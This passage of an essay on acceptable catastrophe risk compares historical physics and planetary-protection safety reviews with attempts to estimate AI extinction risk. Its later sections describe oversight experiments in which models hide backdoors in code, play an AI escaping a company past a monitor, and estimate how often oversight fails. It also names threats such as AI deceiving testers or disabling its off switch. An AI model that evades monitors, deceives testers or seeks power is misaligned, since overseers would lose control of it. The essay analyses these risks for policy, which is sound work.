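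Homeland Security News Wire, which puts the burden of proof on people who warn of AI catastrophe, cites the ignition calculation as a model because the physicists took an alarming hypothesis seriously and investigated it until they had enough evidence to decide. But at Los Alamos, the people who wanted to build the bomb did the investigating. They started from a plausible mechanism for igniting the air and showed that it would fail, without asking Oppenheimer for proof that the air would burn. This is closer to what Russell asks of AI developers.

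### Castle Bravo

Eight years after the ignition report, the Castle Bravo bomb exploded with a yield of 15 megatons instead of the 6 its designers expected. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, an essay about superhuman AI, explains that they thought only the lithium-6 in the fuel would add to the explosion. The lithium-7 also turned into tritium, a hydrogen isotope that fuses easily. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation, and some died, though the number is in dispute.

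Nielsen is glad that the physicists got the lithium wrong and the nitrogen right. Luck may have played a part, but the two calculations were also of different kinds. The bomb's designers made a best estimate, which could be wrong if they left out a reaction. Konopinski and his colleagues calculated a worst case. They didn't know how nitrogen nuclei behave at such temperatures, so they assumed the most dangerous behaviour that physics allowed, and found that the fire would still go out.

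A crude worst-case estimate might have caught the lithium mistake. About 40 per cent of the lithium in Castle Bravo was lithium-6. If the designers had assumed that all the lithium would react as lithium-6 does, they would have scaled their prediction from 6 megatons to 6 / 0.4, or 15. This matches the actual yield only by coincidence, because much of a bomb's energy comes from other reactions, but the estimate would have given them reason to expect far more than 6 megatons.

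A worst-case calculation can justify a plan only if the plan is safe even in the worst case. For superhuman AI, nobody can currently rule out a system that deceives its testers and is capable enough to avoid detection. A developer who copied the Los Alamos policy of exaggerating every unknown danger would therefore have to conclude that the system fails.

### The Moon as evidence

The next alarm came in 1999, as Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State prepared to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides gold nuclei at nearly the speed of light. The physicist Frank Wilczek mentioned in Scientific American that such collisions might make strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing many strange quarks. A strangelet with a negative charge would attract and absorb ordinary nuclei, and it might keep growing until it had consumed the Earth.

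Wilczek was also one of the four physicists who then reviewed the danger in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues). They thought the danger required strange matter to be stable, small lumps of it to last long enough, the collider to be able to make them, and the lumps to be negatively charged. They gave reasons to think each condition unlikely and considered those reasons sufficient.

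They also looked for a natural version of the experiment. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have struck the Moon for about five billion years, and some are heavy nuclei that hit other heavy nuclei. The argument goes as follows:

1. Over its lifetime the Moon has had about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei at energies far below RHIC's.
2. A strangelet made this way would be moving fast, and most would break up before they came to rest. Jaffe and colleagues cut the total by a factor of a million to allow for this, which leaves 10²² useful collisions.
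3. The Moon still exists, so the chance of a dangerous strangelet per collision is probably below one in 10²².
4. RHIC would make about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. The total risk is therefore below 2 × 10⁻¹¹, or one in 50 billion.

Step 1 assumes that iron is a fair substitute for gold and that much lower energies are at least as dangerous. Without those assumptions, far fewer collisions can be counted and the limit is much weaker. The last column of the table shows each limit multiplied by the six billion people then alive.

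| Collisions counted on the Moon | Limit on the risk from ten years of RHIC | Expected deaths at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Iron with iron, far below RHIC's energy | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Gold with iron, far below RHIC's energy | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Iron with iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Gold with iron, at RHIC's energy | None | 6 billion |

In the last row, which is closest to the real experiment, the survival of the Moon gives no reassurance. Jaffe and colleagues trusted the first row, because theory suggests that strangelets form more easily at low energies, and they warned that no limit is possible if people may assume arbitrarily bad physics. Their choice is reasonable, but it makes the natural experiment depend on the same kind of theoretical judgement it was meant to back up.

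Dar, De Rújula and Heinz pointed out a further gap in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (1999). A collider brings two beams together head-on, so it might make strangelets that are almost at rest, whereas strangelets made on the Moon would fly off at nearly the speed of light and shatter. They therefore based their estimate on head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would drift into the clouds that form stars and later destroy the stars in explosions resembling supernovae. Astronomers see too few supernovae for that to happen often, which limits the risk from ten years of RHIC to 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 50 million. Jaffe and colleagues found a gap in this argument too. A strangelet that lasted slightly longer than a ten-millionth of a second could come to rest in the matter around a collider, but would decay long before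 any star could form.

### Limits that were too weak for the stakes

Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, thought the theoretical arguments might well be enough to show that RHIC was safe, but he objected that the physicists had called their limits on the risk reassuring when the limits alone were not. Dar and colleagues wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. If the risk were exactly at their limit, a run of that length would have a 63 per cent chance of destroying the Earth.

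The first version of the Brookhaven review made a similar mistake, describing a limit of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent later guessed at the cause. If a catastrophe at RHIC were nearly certain, the Moon would have met about 10,000 dangerous strangelets, and its survival would be almost impossible. But if the chance of catastrophe were one in 10,000, the Moon would have met about one, and its chance of surviving would have been 37 per cent. The Moon's survival therefore rules out a high risk but leaves one in 10,000 quite possible. By the usual 95 per cent standard, each limit in the table above should be about three times weaker.

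After Kent's criticism, Jaffe and colleagues removed the reassuring phrases, improved their limits about tenfold and declined to say how much risk would be acceptable. Kent believed the US government had authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the first version, and he knew of no effort by Brookhaven to seek approval again. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still sent readers to the uncorrected paper. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study, notes that the press had lost interest by the time the errors became public.

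Kent thought someone should have decided what risk was acceptable before anyone calculated the actual risk. One of the two ways he tried to set that level was to ask how many certain deaths would be tolerable. The limit from Dar and colleagues allows up to 120 expected deaths, and no government would have approved RHIC if it were sure to kill 120 people. Alvaro De Rújula, who led the CERN group, called it "absurd" to multiply a risk limit by the world's population.

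The second approach was to look at existing rules. British guidance on nuclear waste did not accept a risk above one in a million per year of an event that might kill about five people. Allowing the same number of expected deaths from a catastrophe that kills six billion gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year. Counting the future generations who would never live lowers the limit to about 10⁻²² per year. Kent acknowledged that these calculations leave out the benefits of the research, and that others might reasonably reject the figure that counts future generations.

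Some policymakers at Brookhaven and CERN preferred an "asteroid test", which accepts any artificial risk of extinction smaller than the natural risk from asteroids. Kent put the asteroid risk at between one in 100 million and one in a billion per year. He objected to the test, arguing that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year couldn't excuse itself by pointing out that far more die of old age. He added that the asteroid risk is partly avoidable, since engineers are studying ways to deflect asteroids. Russell's limit for AI rests on the same comparison with asteroids, and it is ten million times looser than Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵.

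No one could show that an experiment meets Kent's stricter limit. Suppose physicists are 99.9 per cent sure that the theory ruling out dangerous strangelets is sound, and the Moon's survival limits the risk over ten years to one in 100,000 if it isn't. The total risk is then at most one in 100 million over the ten years, or one in a billion per year, which is still a million times Kent's limit. To meet the limit, they would have to put the chance that the theory is unsound below one in a billion. Kent also warned that the two arguments share assumptions, so multiplying their probabilities understates the risk.

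Kent suggested ways to lower the limits before an experiment starts, such as more theoretical work and cautious preliminary experiments. His earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, proposes appointing one group to make the safety case and another to look for flaws in it. OpenAI's training guidelines now require something similar, though both groups work for the same company.

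### Cosmic rays and the Large Hadron Collider

CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) raised the same questions in 2008, with microscopic black holes as the main worry, but the evidence from nature was much stronger. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy have hit the Earth since it formed. Each of the LHC's two main detectors would see about 10¹⁷ collisions in its lifetime, so the Earth has already undergone the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes, the Sun about a billion, and the stars of the visible universe about 10³¹.

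The speed problem returned, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would move fast and might pass straight through the Earth, while one made at the LHC might stay. Ellis and colleagues answered it with several arguments, so that the conclusion didn't depend on any one of them:

- Under Einstein's theory of gravity, the LHC can't make black holes at all. They become possible only if space has extra dimensions that we don't notice.
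- Black holes that small should evaporate almost at once. Nobody has observed this directly, but any black hole that two particles can make should also be able to decay back into particles.
- If they didn't evaporate, most would carry an electric charge. Charged ones made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, billions of them, without visible effect.
- Neutral ones would have stopped inside white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are extremely dense. If there were one or two extra dimensions, they would have damaged those stars in ways astronomers could detect. With three or more, they would grow so slowly that the Earth would survive for billions of years.

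Ellis and colleagues concluded that there was "no basis for any conceivable threat" and, like the Los Alamos physicists, gave no probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* reports that nobody has published one for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, and that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the LHC reviewers, gave the figure of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ orally. To gauge how often such assessments are wrong, it cites research that found flawed statistics in about a tenth of the articles sampled from two elite journals. Ord and colleagues, who used the LHC as their test case, say the hard sciences may make fewer errors than other fields. The LHC arguments overlap less than the two for RHIC, since the evidence from dense stars holds even if black holes don't evaporate.

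The review is weaker on independence. Although Kent had asked for experts with no stake in the experiment, CERN's management commissioned the review, and four of its five authors worked in CERN's theory division.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) raised another limitation of nature's experiments in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* People can only live on a planet that has survived, so they would find their own planet intact even if most others had been destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom tried to correct for this by using the Earth's fairly late formation in the history of the universe, and concluded that natural catastrophes of this kind happen less than once in a billion years. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* objects that the calculation works only if the catastrophes would also have stopped planets from forming, which is implausible for most of them.

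The general warning holds even if their figure is wrong. It hardly affects the evidence from distant stars, because astronomers could see if a star had disappeared. It matters more for another RHIC scenario, in which a collision tips empty space into a new state that spreads at the speed of light. Jaffe and colleagues put the risk of this below 2 × 10⁻³⁶, because about 10⁴⁷ similar collisions have already happened in the part of the universe that could have affected us. The warning applies to this estimate because nobody would be here to count those collisions if one of them had triggered the change.

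### Microbes on Mars and Europa

Planetary scientists went further than the physicists and wrote numeric targets into their rules. In the 1960s the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), the international body that advises on such rules, aimed to keep the total chance of contaminating Mars during its exploration to one in 1,000. To see whether a mission fits within its share, planners multiply several factors together, an approach that goes back to work by Carl Sagan and Sidney Coleman. In simplified form, the expected number of Earth microbes that start to grow is

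*N* × *S* × *I* × *R* × *G*

where *N* is the number of microbes on the spacecraft at launch, *S* the fraction that survive the journey, *I* the chance that the spacecraft reaches the surface, *R* the chance that a microbe gets out, and *G* the chance that it then grows. When the result is small, it is close to the probability of contamination.

Suppose, using invented figures for everything except *G*, that a lander carries 300,000 microbes, a tenth survive, the landing is certain, and one in 100 gets out. That leaves 300 live microbes on Mars, so the contamination risk is about 300 times *G*. NASA used a *G* of one in a million for its two Viking landers, which reached Mars in 1976. In 1978, using Viking's results, a US panel put *G* below one in ten billion for most of the surface. The same lander would have a risk of about three in 10,000 with NASA's value, which fails a one-in-10,000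 limit, and less than three in 100 million with the panel's, which easily passes.

Errors in the other factors accumulate too. If planners could be wrong by a factor of ten either way about each of five factors, and the errors are independent, the product could typically be wrong by a factor of about 170 either way. If all the errors lean the same way, it could be wrong by a factor of as much as 100,000.

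For Mars landers, COSPAR later replaced the formula with limits on what technicians can measure. An ordinary lander may carry at most 300,000 bacterial spores on its surfaces, which staff check by swabbing parts of them before launch. COSPAR kept the formula for icy moons such as Europa, which has an ocean under its ice, and limits the chance of a live microbe reaching the water to one in 10,000 per mission.

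In 2012 a committee of the US National Research Council advised NASA to drop the formula for icy moons as well, because the factors might not be independent and nobody knew them well enough, especially the chance of growth in an ocean that no one had sampled. The committee instead proposed a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the destination has liquid water, whether it has a source of energy that microbes could use, and whether the spacecraft could reach a habitable region within the next 1,000 years. If scientists couldn't rule out contamination at any step, the mission would have to heat the spacecraft to kill the microbes that could grow there. COSPAR nevertheless kept its one-in-10,000 limit for Europa and for Enceladus, a moon of Saturn.

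Bringing samples back from Mars is the closest of these cases to AI, because the fear is that something harmful could escape and multiply on Earth. COSPAR's rules for it contain no probability. They require a sealed container and a mission design in which no exposed hardware that has touched Mars returns to Earth. In 2012, a European Science Foundation panel recommended keeping the chance of releasing a single unsterilised particle larger than 0.01 micrometres below one in a million. That limit covers the failure of the container, which engineers can test by dropping, heating and puncturing containers. It doesn't cover the chance that Mars has life or that such life would be harmful, because nobody can estimate either.

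### Which of these arguments exist for AI

The most convincing of these arguments relied on physics with a wide margin or on many natural trials, not on a probability of catastrophe. Physicists who disagreed could check the energy losses of hot air or the number of cosmic rays, but they had no comparable way to check Compton's figure or the value of *G* for Mars.

AI developers have a limited version of the physical margin. A model that fails at the simplest steps of a cyberattack, however hard testers push it, can't carry out the whole attack, which is the reasoning behind capability thresholds. The margin shrinks as models improve, and for a superhuman system it is gone by definition. No limit comparable to the rate at which hot air radiates energy caps what such a system could do. Nielsen adds that a safety argument covers only the dangers its writers know about, and that superhuman AI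 might quickly discover technologies as unexpected as the lithium reaction was.

There is no natural experiment for superhuman AI either. The equivalent of cosmic rays would be other civilisations that had built it, and astronomers have found no other civilisations. The closest case on Earth is the arrival of humans, who, as Nielsen says, wiped out many species without malice, because it was convenient. That is weak evidence that superhuman AI would be dangerous, since those species neither designed nor trained humans.

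Anyone who wants a figure for the total risk from AI has to multiply guesses, as the planners of Mars missions did with less at stake. The planners' later methods are easier to copy. Critics of P(doom) already favour limits on things that inspectors can count. A regulator could also ask whether a system can copy itself or reach the internet, and treat "we can't rule it out" as a yes. It could set a numeric target for the containment and leave the AI's intentions out of the calculation, provided the tests include a determined attempt to break out, because a superhuman system, unlike Mars rocks, could look for weak points.

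## What attempts to compute the figure for AI have produced

The largest attempt to estimate the risk was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran between June and October 2022. In it, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters estimated the chances of various disasters. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 per cent.

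Those medians differ by a factor of eight. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a factor of 100, which compares high estimates from the experts with low ones from the superforecasters.

### Four months of argument

Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so the organisers offered money for persuading others and for correctly predicting what other participants would forecast. Participants worked in teams and wrote down their reasons. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few people changed their minds, even among the most active.

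The people who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk. This is weak evidence that low estimates are right, because people who already think like most of the group can predict its forecasts more easily. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to prove them wrong.

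The experts may not have been typical of their fields. About half dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Some 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, and many in that movement treat preventing extinction as a priority. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war, so part of the gap probably reflects a general outlook on danger rather than knowledge of AI.

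The wording of a question can matter far more than any of this. In a separate survey of 912 college graduates, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause was 5 per cent. When the organisers gave the same people examples of very unlikely events and asked for odds, the median fell to one in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on experts, who had already thought through their views, and on superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the tournament didn't test it, and even an effect a thousand times smaller would change estimates by a factor of 750.

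### The first questions with answers

By 2025 the organisers could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
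| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts by a factor of about 65 (the product of one column divided by the product of the other). But one mistake, expecting AI to improve more slowly than it did, would explain all four. If we treat them as a single surprise, the factor is only about 2.5.

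The experts did no better than the superforecasters across all 38 questions. Both groups, especially the experts, were too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen. The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risk.

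The surprises in AI progress are only indirect evidence about extinction risk. In a survey at the end of the tournament, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225 per cent, or 1 per cent if people build human-level or similarly transformative AI by 2070. So a superforecaster who became certain of such AI by 2070 would still have put the risk at about a third of the experts' 3 per cent. The rest of the disagreement is about what such an AI would do, which benchmark results can't settle.

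### The estimates of 2026

In July 2026 researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland published a survey of 272 experts who rated 24 risks from AI. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* reports that the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. The highest figure was 21.5 per cent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

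An outcome counted as "catastrophic" if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or had "civilizational-scale intangible impacts". A single hurricane can do $100 billion of damage. Axios introduced the results as a one-in-five chance of harm that could kill millions, but the 21 per cent figure for cyberattacks and weapons would include a cyberattack that cost more than $100 billion and killed nobody.

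The 24 risks also overlap, since an AI that helps someone make a weapon counts under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85 per cent. If they were all aspects of the same few events, it could be as low as 21.5 per cent. Neither figure is the chance of extinction, because the survey doesn't separate extinction from other catastrophes.

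The estimates that circulated in September 2026 were personal. Hubinger gave his figure of more than 10 per cent while supporting Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios listed it alongside Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent for extinction and Amodei's 25 per cent for things going "really, really badly". Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, gave no percentage. He expected people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they built it without more robust alignment, and said most people could then die. According to Axios, the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has given figures of 99 per cent or more.

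Spread evenly over the years, Hubinger's 10 per cent within a decade is about 1 per cent a year. The 3 per cent by 2100 from the tournament's AI experts is about 0.04 per cent a year, which is 27 times lower. None of these people published a calculation with their estimate, so outsiders can't tell which assumption accounts for the difference.

### Multiplying the steps

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who then worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, did publish his assumptions. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) he divided one route to disaster into six steps and estimated the probability of each, supposing that all the earlier ones had happened:

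1. By 2070, people can afford to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand strategy (65 per cent).
2. They have strong incentives to do so (80 per cent).
3. It is much harder to build aligned systems than misaligned ones that are still attractive to use (40 per cent).
4. Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65 per cent).
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40 per cent).
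6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95 per cent).

The product is about 5 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

Critics of such chains argue that adding steps lowers the total probability, because most people hesitate to say that anything is more than 90 per cent likely. If someone gives 90 per cent to each of six nearly certain steps, the total is 53 per cent. With ten such steps it is 35 per cent, even though the person's beliefs about the disaster haven't changed.

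People also find it hard to estimate a step's probability on the assumption that all the earlier steps have happened. For example, two steps might both depend on whether alignment is hard, which is an even bet. Each step has a 90 per cent chance if alignment is hard and a 10 per cent chance if it is easy. Each step's overall chance is then 50 per cent, and multiplying these gives 25 per cent. But if the first step happens, alignment is probably hard, which raises the chance of the second to 82 per cent. The chance of both steps happening is therefore 41 per cent.

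A chain of conditional probabilities covers only one route to catastrophe. Carlsmith's leaves out people who deliberately use an obedient AI to do enormous harm, so the total risk from AI must be higher than the risk from the route he considers.

The opposite bias gets less attention. People are as reluctant to say 2 per cent as 98 per cent, so the product seldom gets very small. Someone who knew nothing and gave all six steps even odds would get 1.6 per cent. A result of one in a million would require an average of 10 per cent per step, whereas Carlsmith's steps average about 61 per cent. We would therefore expect a person with no strong opinions to get roughly a few per cent from six steps.

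When Open Philanthropy's invited reviewers estimated the probability of each step for themselves, their overall estimates ranged from less than one in 100,000 to more than 70 per cent. Working through the steps showed that they differed mainly on how hard alignment would be and whether people could correct a system that went wrong, but it didn't bring their estimates closer together.

### Ranges instead of single values

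A single figure, such as the 40 per cent Carlsmith gave one step, doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. Froolow's *"Dissolving" AI Risk* (2022), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, replaced Carlsmith's figures with ranges taken from many people's estimates. Most combinations of plausible values gave a risk well below the average, and a few gave a very high one.

Suppose a disaster requires three steps, and you think the true probability of each is equally likely to be 1, 10 or 100 per cent. There are 27 equally likely combinations.

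| Total risk | Combinations | Contribution to the average risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 3.7 |
| 10% | 3 | 1.1 |
| 1% | 6 | 0.2 |
| 0.1% | 7 | 0.03 |
| 0.01% or less | 10 | 0.002 |

Across the 27 combinations, the median risk is 0.1 per cent and the mean is 5.1 per cent. Nearly three-quarters of the mean comes from the single combination in which disaster is certain. In another combination, the risk is exactly one in a million.

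Without changing any assumptions, someone can quote the median to reassure people or the mean to alarm them. The mean is the right figure for a decision that affects everyone once, because it is your overall probability that the disaster happens. A low median means that you probably live in a fairly safe world and could confirm this by learning more about the three steps.

The mean also depends heavily on the top of the range. Lowering the highest value for each step from 100 to 50 per cent cuts the mean from 5.1 to 0.8 per cent but only halves the median. The result is therefore most sensitive to the judgement the analyst is least certain of, which is how bad the worst plausible case is.

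The result can also depend on how analysts average different reference classes. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, estimated what share of species die out when a newly capable species appears, using cases such as the loss of large animals after humans arrived. The estimates ran from zero to 67 per cent. Their weighted arithmetic mean was 6.69 per cent, but their weighted geometric mean, which gives small values much more influence, was 0.524 per cent, about one-thirteenth as large.

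### The "Compton constant"

Max Tegmark and three students at MIT tried to replace some of this guesswork with measurement. Tegmark calls the probability that powerful AI escapes human control the "Compton constant", after the Trinity physicist. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025), they studied whether weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones, which is how several companies hope to keep control of superhuman AI.

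They set language models against each other in four games. One model, the Guard, tries to catch or stop another, the Houdini:

- In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and the Guard has to choose the right one.
- In Mafia, five Guards try to work out which of the six players is secretly eliminating the others.
- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a malicious function in a program, and the Guard inspects it.
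- In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI that is trying to escape from a fictional company. The Guard plays its monitor, and a third model narrates what happens and decides who won.

The researchers turned the results into Elo ratings, the system that chess uses. If the Houdini's rating exceeds the Guard's by *D* points, the Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

so a Guard wins half its games against an equal opponent and 9 per cent against one rated 400 points higher. They compared each model's rating in a game with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, and fitted a line for Guards and another for Houdinis. With those lines they could estimate how a Guard would do against a Houdini of any general ability.

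"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" also calculates the chance of success when people supervise in stages, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the chances multiply. The paper calls the overseer the Guard and the model trying to evade oversight the Houdini. Suppose the Guard has a 400-point Elo advantage when the two are equal in general ability, and both improve at the same rate as general ability rises. If the Houdini's general ability is 400 points higher than the Guard's, one stage succeeds 50 per cent of the time and two stages 58 per cent. If it is 1,200 points higher, a single stage succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and the best plan, six stages, succeeds 19 per cent of the time.

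With the measured lines and a general gap of 400 points, the best plan succeeded in 51.7 per cent of cases for Debate, 13.5 per cent for Mafia, 10.0 per cent for Backdoor Code and 9.4 per cent for Wargames. A judge who picks a side at random in Debate is right half the time, which makes that result less encouraging.

Tegmark put the Compton constant at 90 per cent, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*, which doesn't explain how he got the figure. It matches the failure rates for Backdoor Code and Wargames in a paper by Engels and colleagues. In the body of the paper, they are more careful, saying that their method would estimate the risk of losing control if researchers applied it to more realistic settings.

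Getting from the games to 90 per cent requires assuming that the fitted lines continue beyond the models tested, that a superhuman system would be about 400 points ahead of its first overseer, and that failing at one of these games is like losing control of a real system. The second assumption may be too optimistic, since the gap could be much larger. The third is the weakest. Engels and colleagues instructed the models to deceive, and they acknowledge that playing an escape game is very different from escaping. Stronger models did better at the backdoor game because more of their backdoors worked, not because they hid them better. A real developer would have isolation and monitoring as well as a single Guard, and could decline to build the next model if supervision of the current one looked doubtful.

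The measurements are still useful for comparing methods of supervision. In Debate, Guards improved as their general ability rose, while Houdinis hardly improved, so a developer has some reason to prefer supervision that works like Debate. That reason holds even if the 90 per cent figure is wrong, just as Rasmussen's ranking of reactor dangers didn't depend on his total being right.

Engels and colleagues also show how the unit affects the result. If people hand over to a stronger system at regular intervals τ, and each handover has a probability *p* of losing control for good, there is an even chance of having lost control after a time of

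τ × log(1/2) / log(1 − *p*)

With an independent one-in-a-million risk at each handover, the cumulative risk reaches 50% after about 1,900 years if handovers happen daily, or about 16 months if they happen every minute.

Later sources have misquoted Compton's own limit. Engels and colleagues give it as three in 100,000, ten times the figure in Buck's interview. PC Gamer gives it as one in three million, the same mistake Scientific American made.

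### Models borrowed from engineering

An analyst can also treat loss of control like a reactor accident and draw a bow-tie diagram, which engineers in other industries use to join a fault tree to an event tree. The feared event goes in the middle, with its causes and the barriers against them on the left and its consequences on the right.

Suppose an analyst lists six threats, such as an AI that deceives its testers or disables its off switch. Each has a 15 per cent chance of arising and must get past three barriers, each of which fails half the time. The chance of losing control is about 6 × 0.15 × 0.5³, or 11 per cent. To allow for uncertainty, the analyst lets every barrier's failure rate vary between 40 and 60 per cent, draws thousands of random combinations and finds that nine out of ten results fall between about 10 and 12 per cent.

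That range is misleadingly narrow because the analyst drew each of the 18 failure rates separately, so the high and low ones mostly cancelled out. But if people overrate one barrier against AI, they probably overrate the others. If all the barriers fail 60 per cent of the time, the risk is 19 per cent, and if they all fail 40 per cent of the time, it is 6 per cent, a spread that running more simulations wouldn't reveal.

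The inputs are a bigger problem, because without failure records like those Rasmussen's team had, an analyst has to take the rates from published opinions. Expert agreement with the total is then not independent support for it, because the experts supplied the inputs.

Modellers have more evidence to use for cyberattacks. SaferAI, a French organisation that assesses AI risk, published nine models of AI-assisted attacks in December 2025. Each divides an attack into stages and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. The modellers asked human experts, and language models playing the part of experts, to estimate each of these from a given score on a hacking benchmark, then combined the answers by simulation.

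In an invented example, a hundred criminal groups each make ten attempts a year, 2 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000, for a total of $10 million a year. If AI adds 50 groups, doubles each group's attempts and raises the success rate to 3 per cent, the total becomes $45 million a year. Insurers and police have some data on the starting figures, and a modeller can compare the predicted total with later losses. A government could set a numeric target for harm of this kind and eventually find out whether companies had met it.

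One objection is that the modellers could have asked the experts for the total loss directly. If experts can estimate each of the four inputs to within a factor of three, and their errors are independent, the product will typically be right to within a factor of nine. An expert who can guess the total to within a factor of nine would do as well with much less work. If the errors all lean the same way, the model could be wrong by a factor of 81, and the direct guess might be better. Researchers could use past cyberattacks to test whether experts estimate the inputs more accurately than the total.

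The case for the detailed model is that people can use it without trusting its total. A bank can see whether AI is mainly bringing in new attackers or making existing ones more successful, and so decide whether to spend on stopping simple attacks or sophisticated ones. When a new AI system gets a higher benchmark score, the modellers can update one input without asking everybody to guess again.

### How far the figures are from one in a million

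The next table compares the main estimates with a target of one in a million. The estimates cover different events and periods, so the last column shows only roughly how far each is from the target.

| Estimate | Event | Figure | Multiple of one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2030 | 0.0001% | 1 |
| Median superforecaster, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3,800 |
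| Median AI expert, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | 5% | 50,000 |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction from AI within a decade | More than 10% | More than 100,000 |
| Tegmark, 2025 | Loss of control of superhuman AI | 90% | 900,000 |

Apart from the forecast for 2030, these figures are closer to each other than to the target of one in a million. The highest is about 240 times the lowest, and the lowest is 3,800 times the target.

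Individual forecasts varied much more than the medians. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament data, finds that among participants who gave a nonzero answer, the fifth percentile for extinction from AI was about 1.2 in 100 million a year, or about one in a million by 2100. The annual figure is almost exactly Russell's limit. A few per cent of participants, mostly superforecasters, answered zero, so roughly a tenth of all participants thought that AI already met Russell's limit or came close to it.

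The forecast for 2030 shows that people can easily produce a figure of one in a million, but its basis is less clear. It probably rested mainly on the belief that nobody would build dangerous AI so soon. Superforecasters gave only a 1 per cent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would agree by 2030 that human-level AI existed, compared with the experts' 9 per cent. If all the risk came from that 1 per cent, the forecast implies a one in 10,000 chance of extinction by 2030 even if such AI arrived. The same forecasters had underestimated how fast AI would improve on all four questions in the earlier table.

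The other methods would need far more evidence than anyone has collected. In the oversight games, a Guard that failed once in a million games would need a rating 2,400 points above the Houdini's, about the lead that the world's best chess player has over a beginner. The researchers played 50 Wargames for each pair of models. Even if a Guard had won all 50, the 3/*n* rule would have allowed a failure rate of up to 6 per cent. A calculation based on a chain of steps can give a figure of one in a million, as one of the 27 combinations did, but if there is any doubt about the steps, the dangerous combinations account for most of the overall estimate.

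A company could easily get a figure below the target by choosing how to ask for estimates and how to combine them. Suppose the limit is one in a million and the company consults 100 assessors, of whom 99 put the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion and one puts it at 1 per cent. The median is one in a billion, well below the limit. The mean is about one in 10,000, a hundred times over it. Asking for odds instead of percentages might lower both. A regulator that sets a numeric target would therefore also have to specify the wording of the question, who answers it and how to combine the answers, before anyone knows the result.

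## How to choose when the probability is only a range

Suppose a regulator has settled the wording of the question, the assessors and the method of combining their answers, and everyone accepts the resulting probability. The regulator still has to decide whether that probability is low enough, which depends on what people would lose by waiting for a safer system.

### The break-even risk

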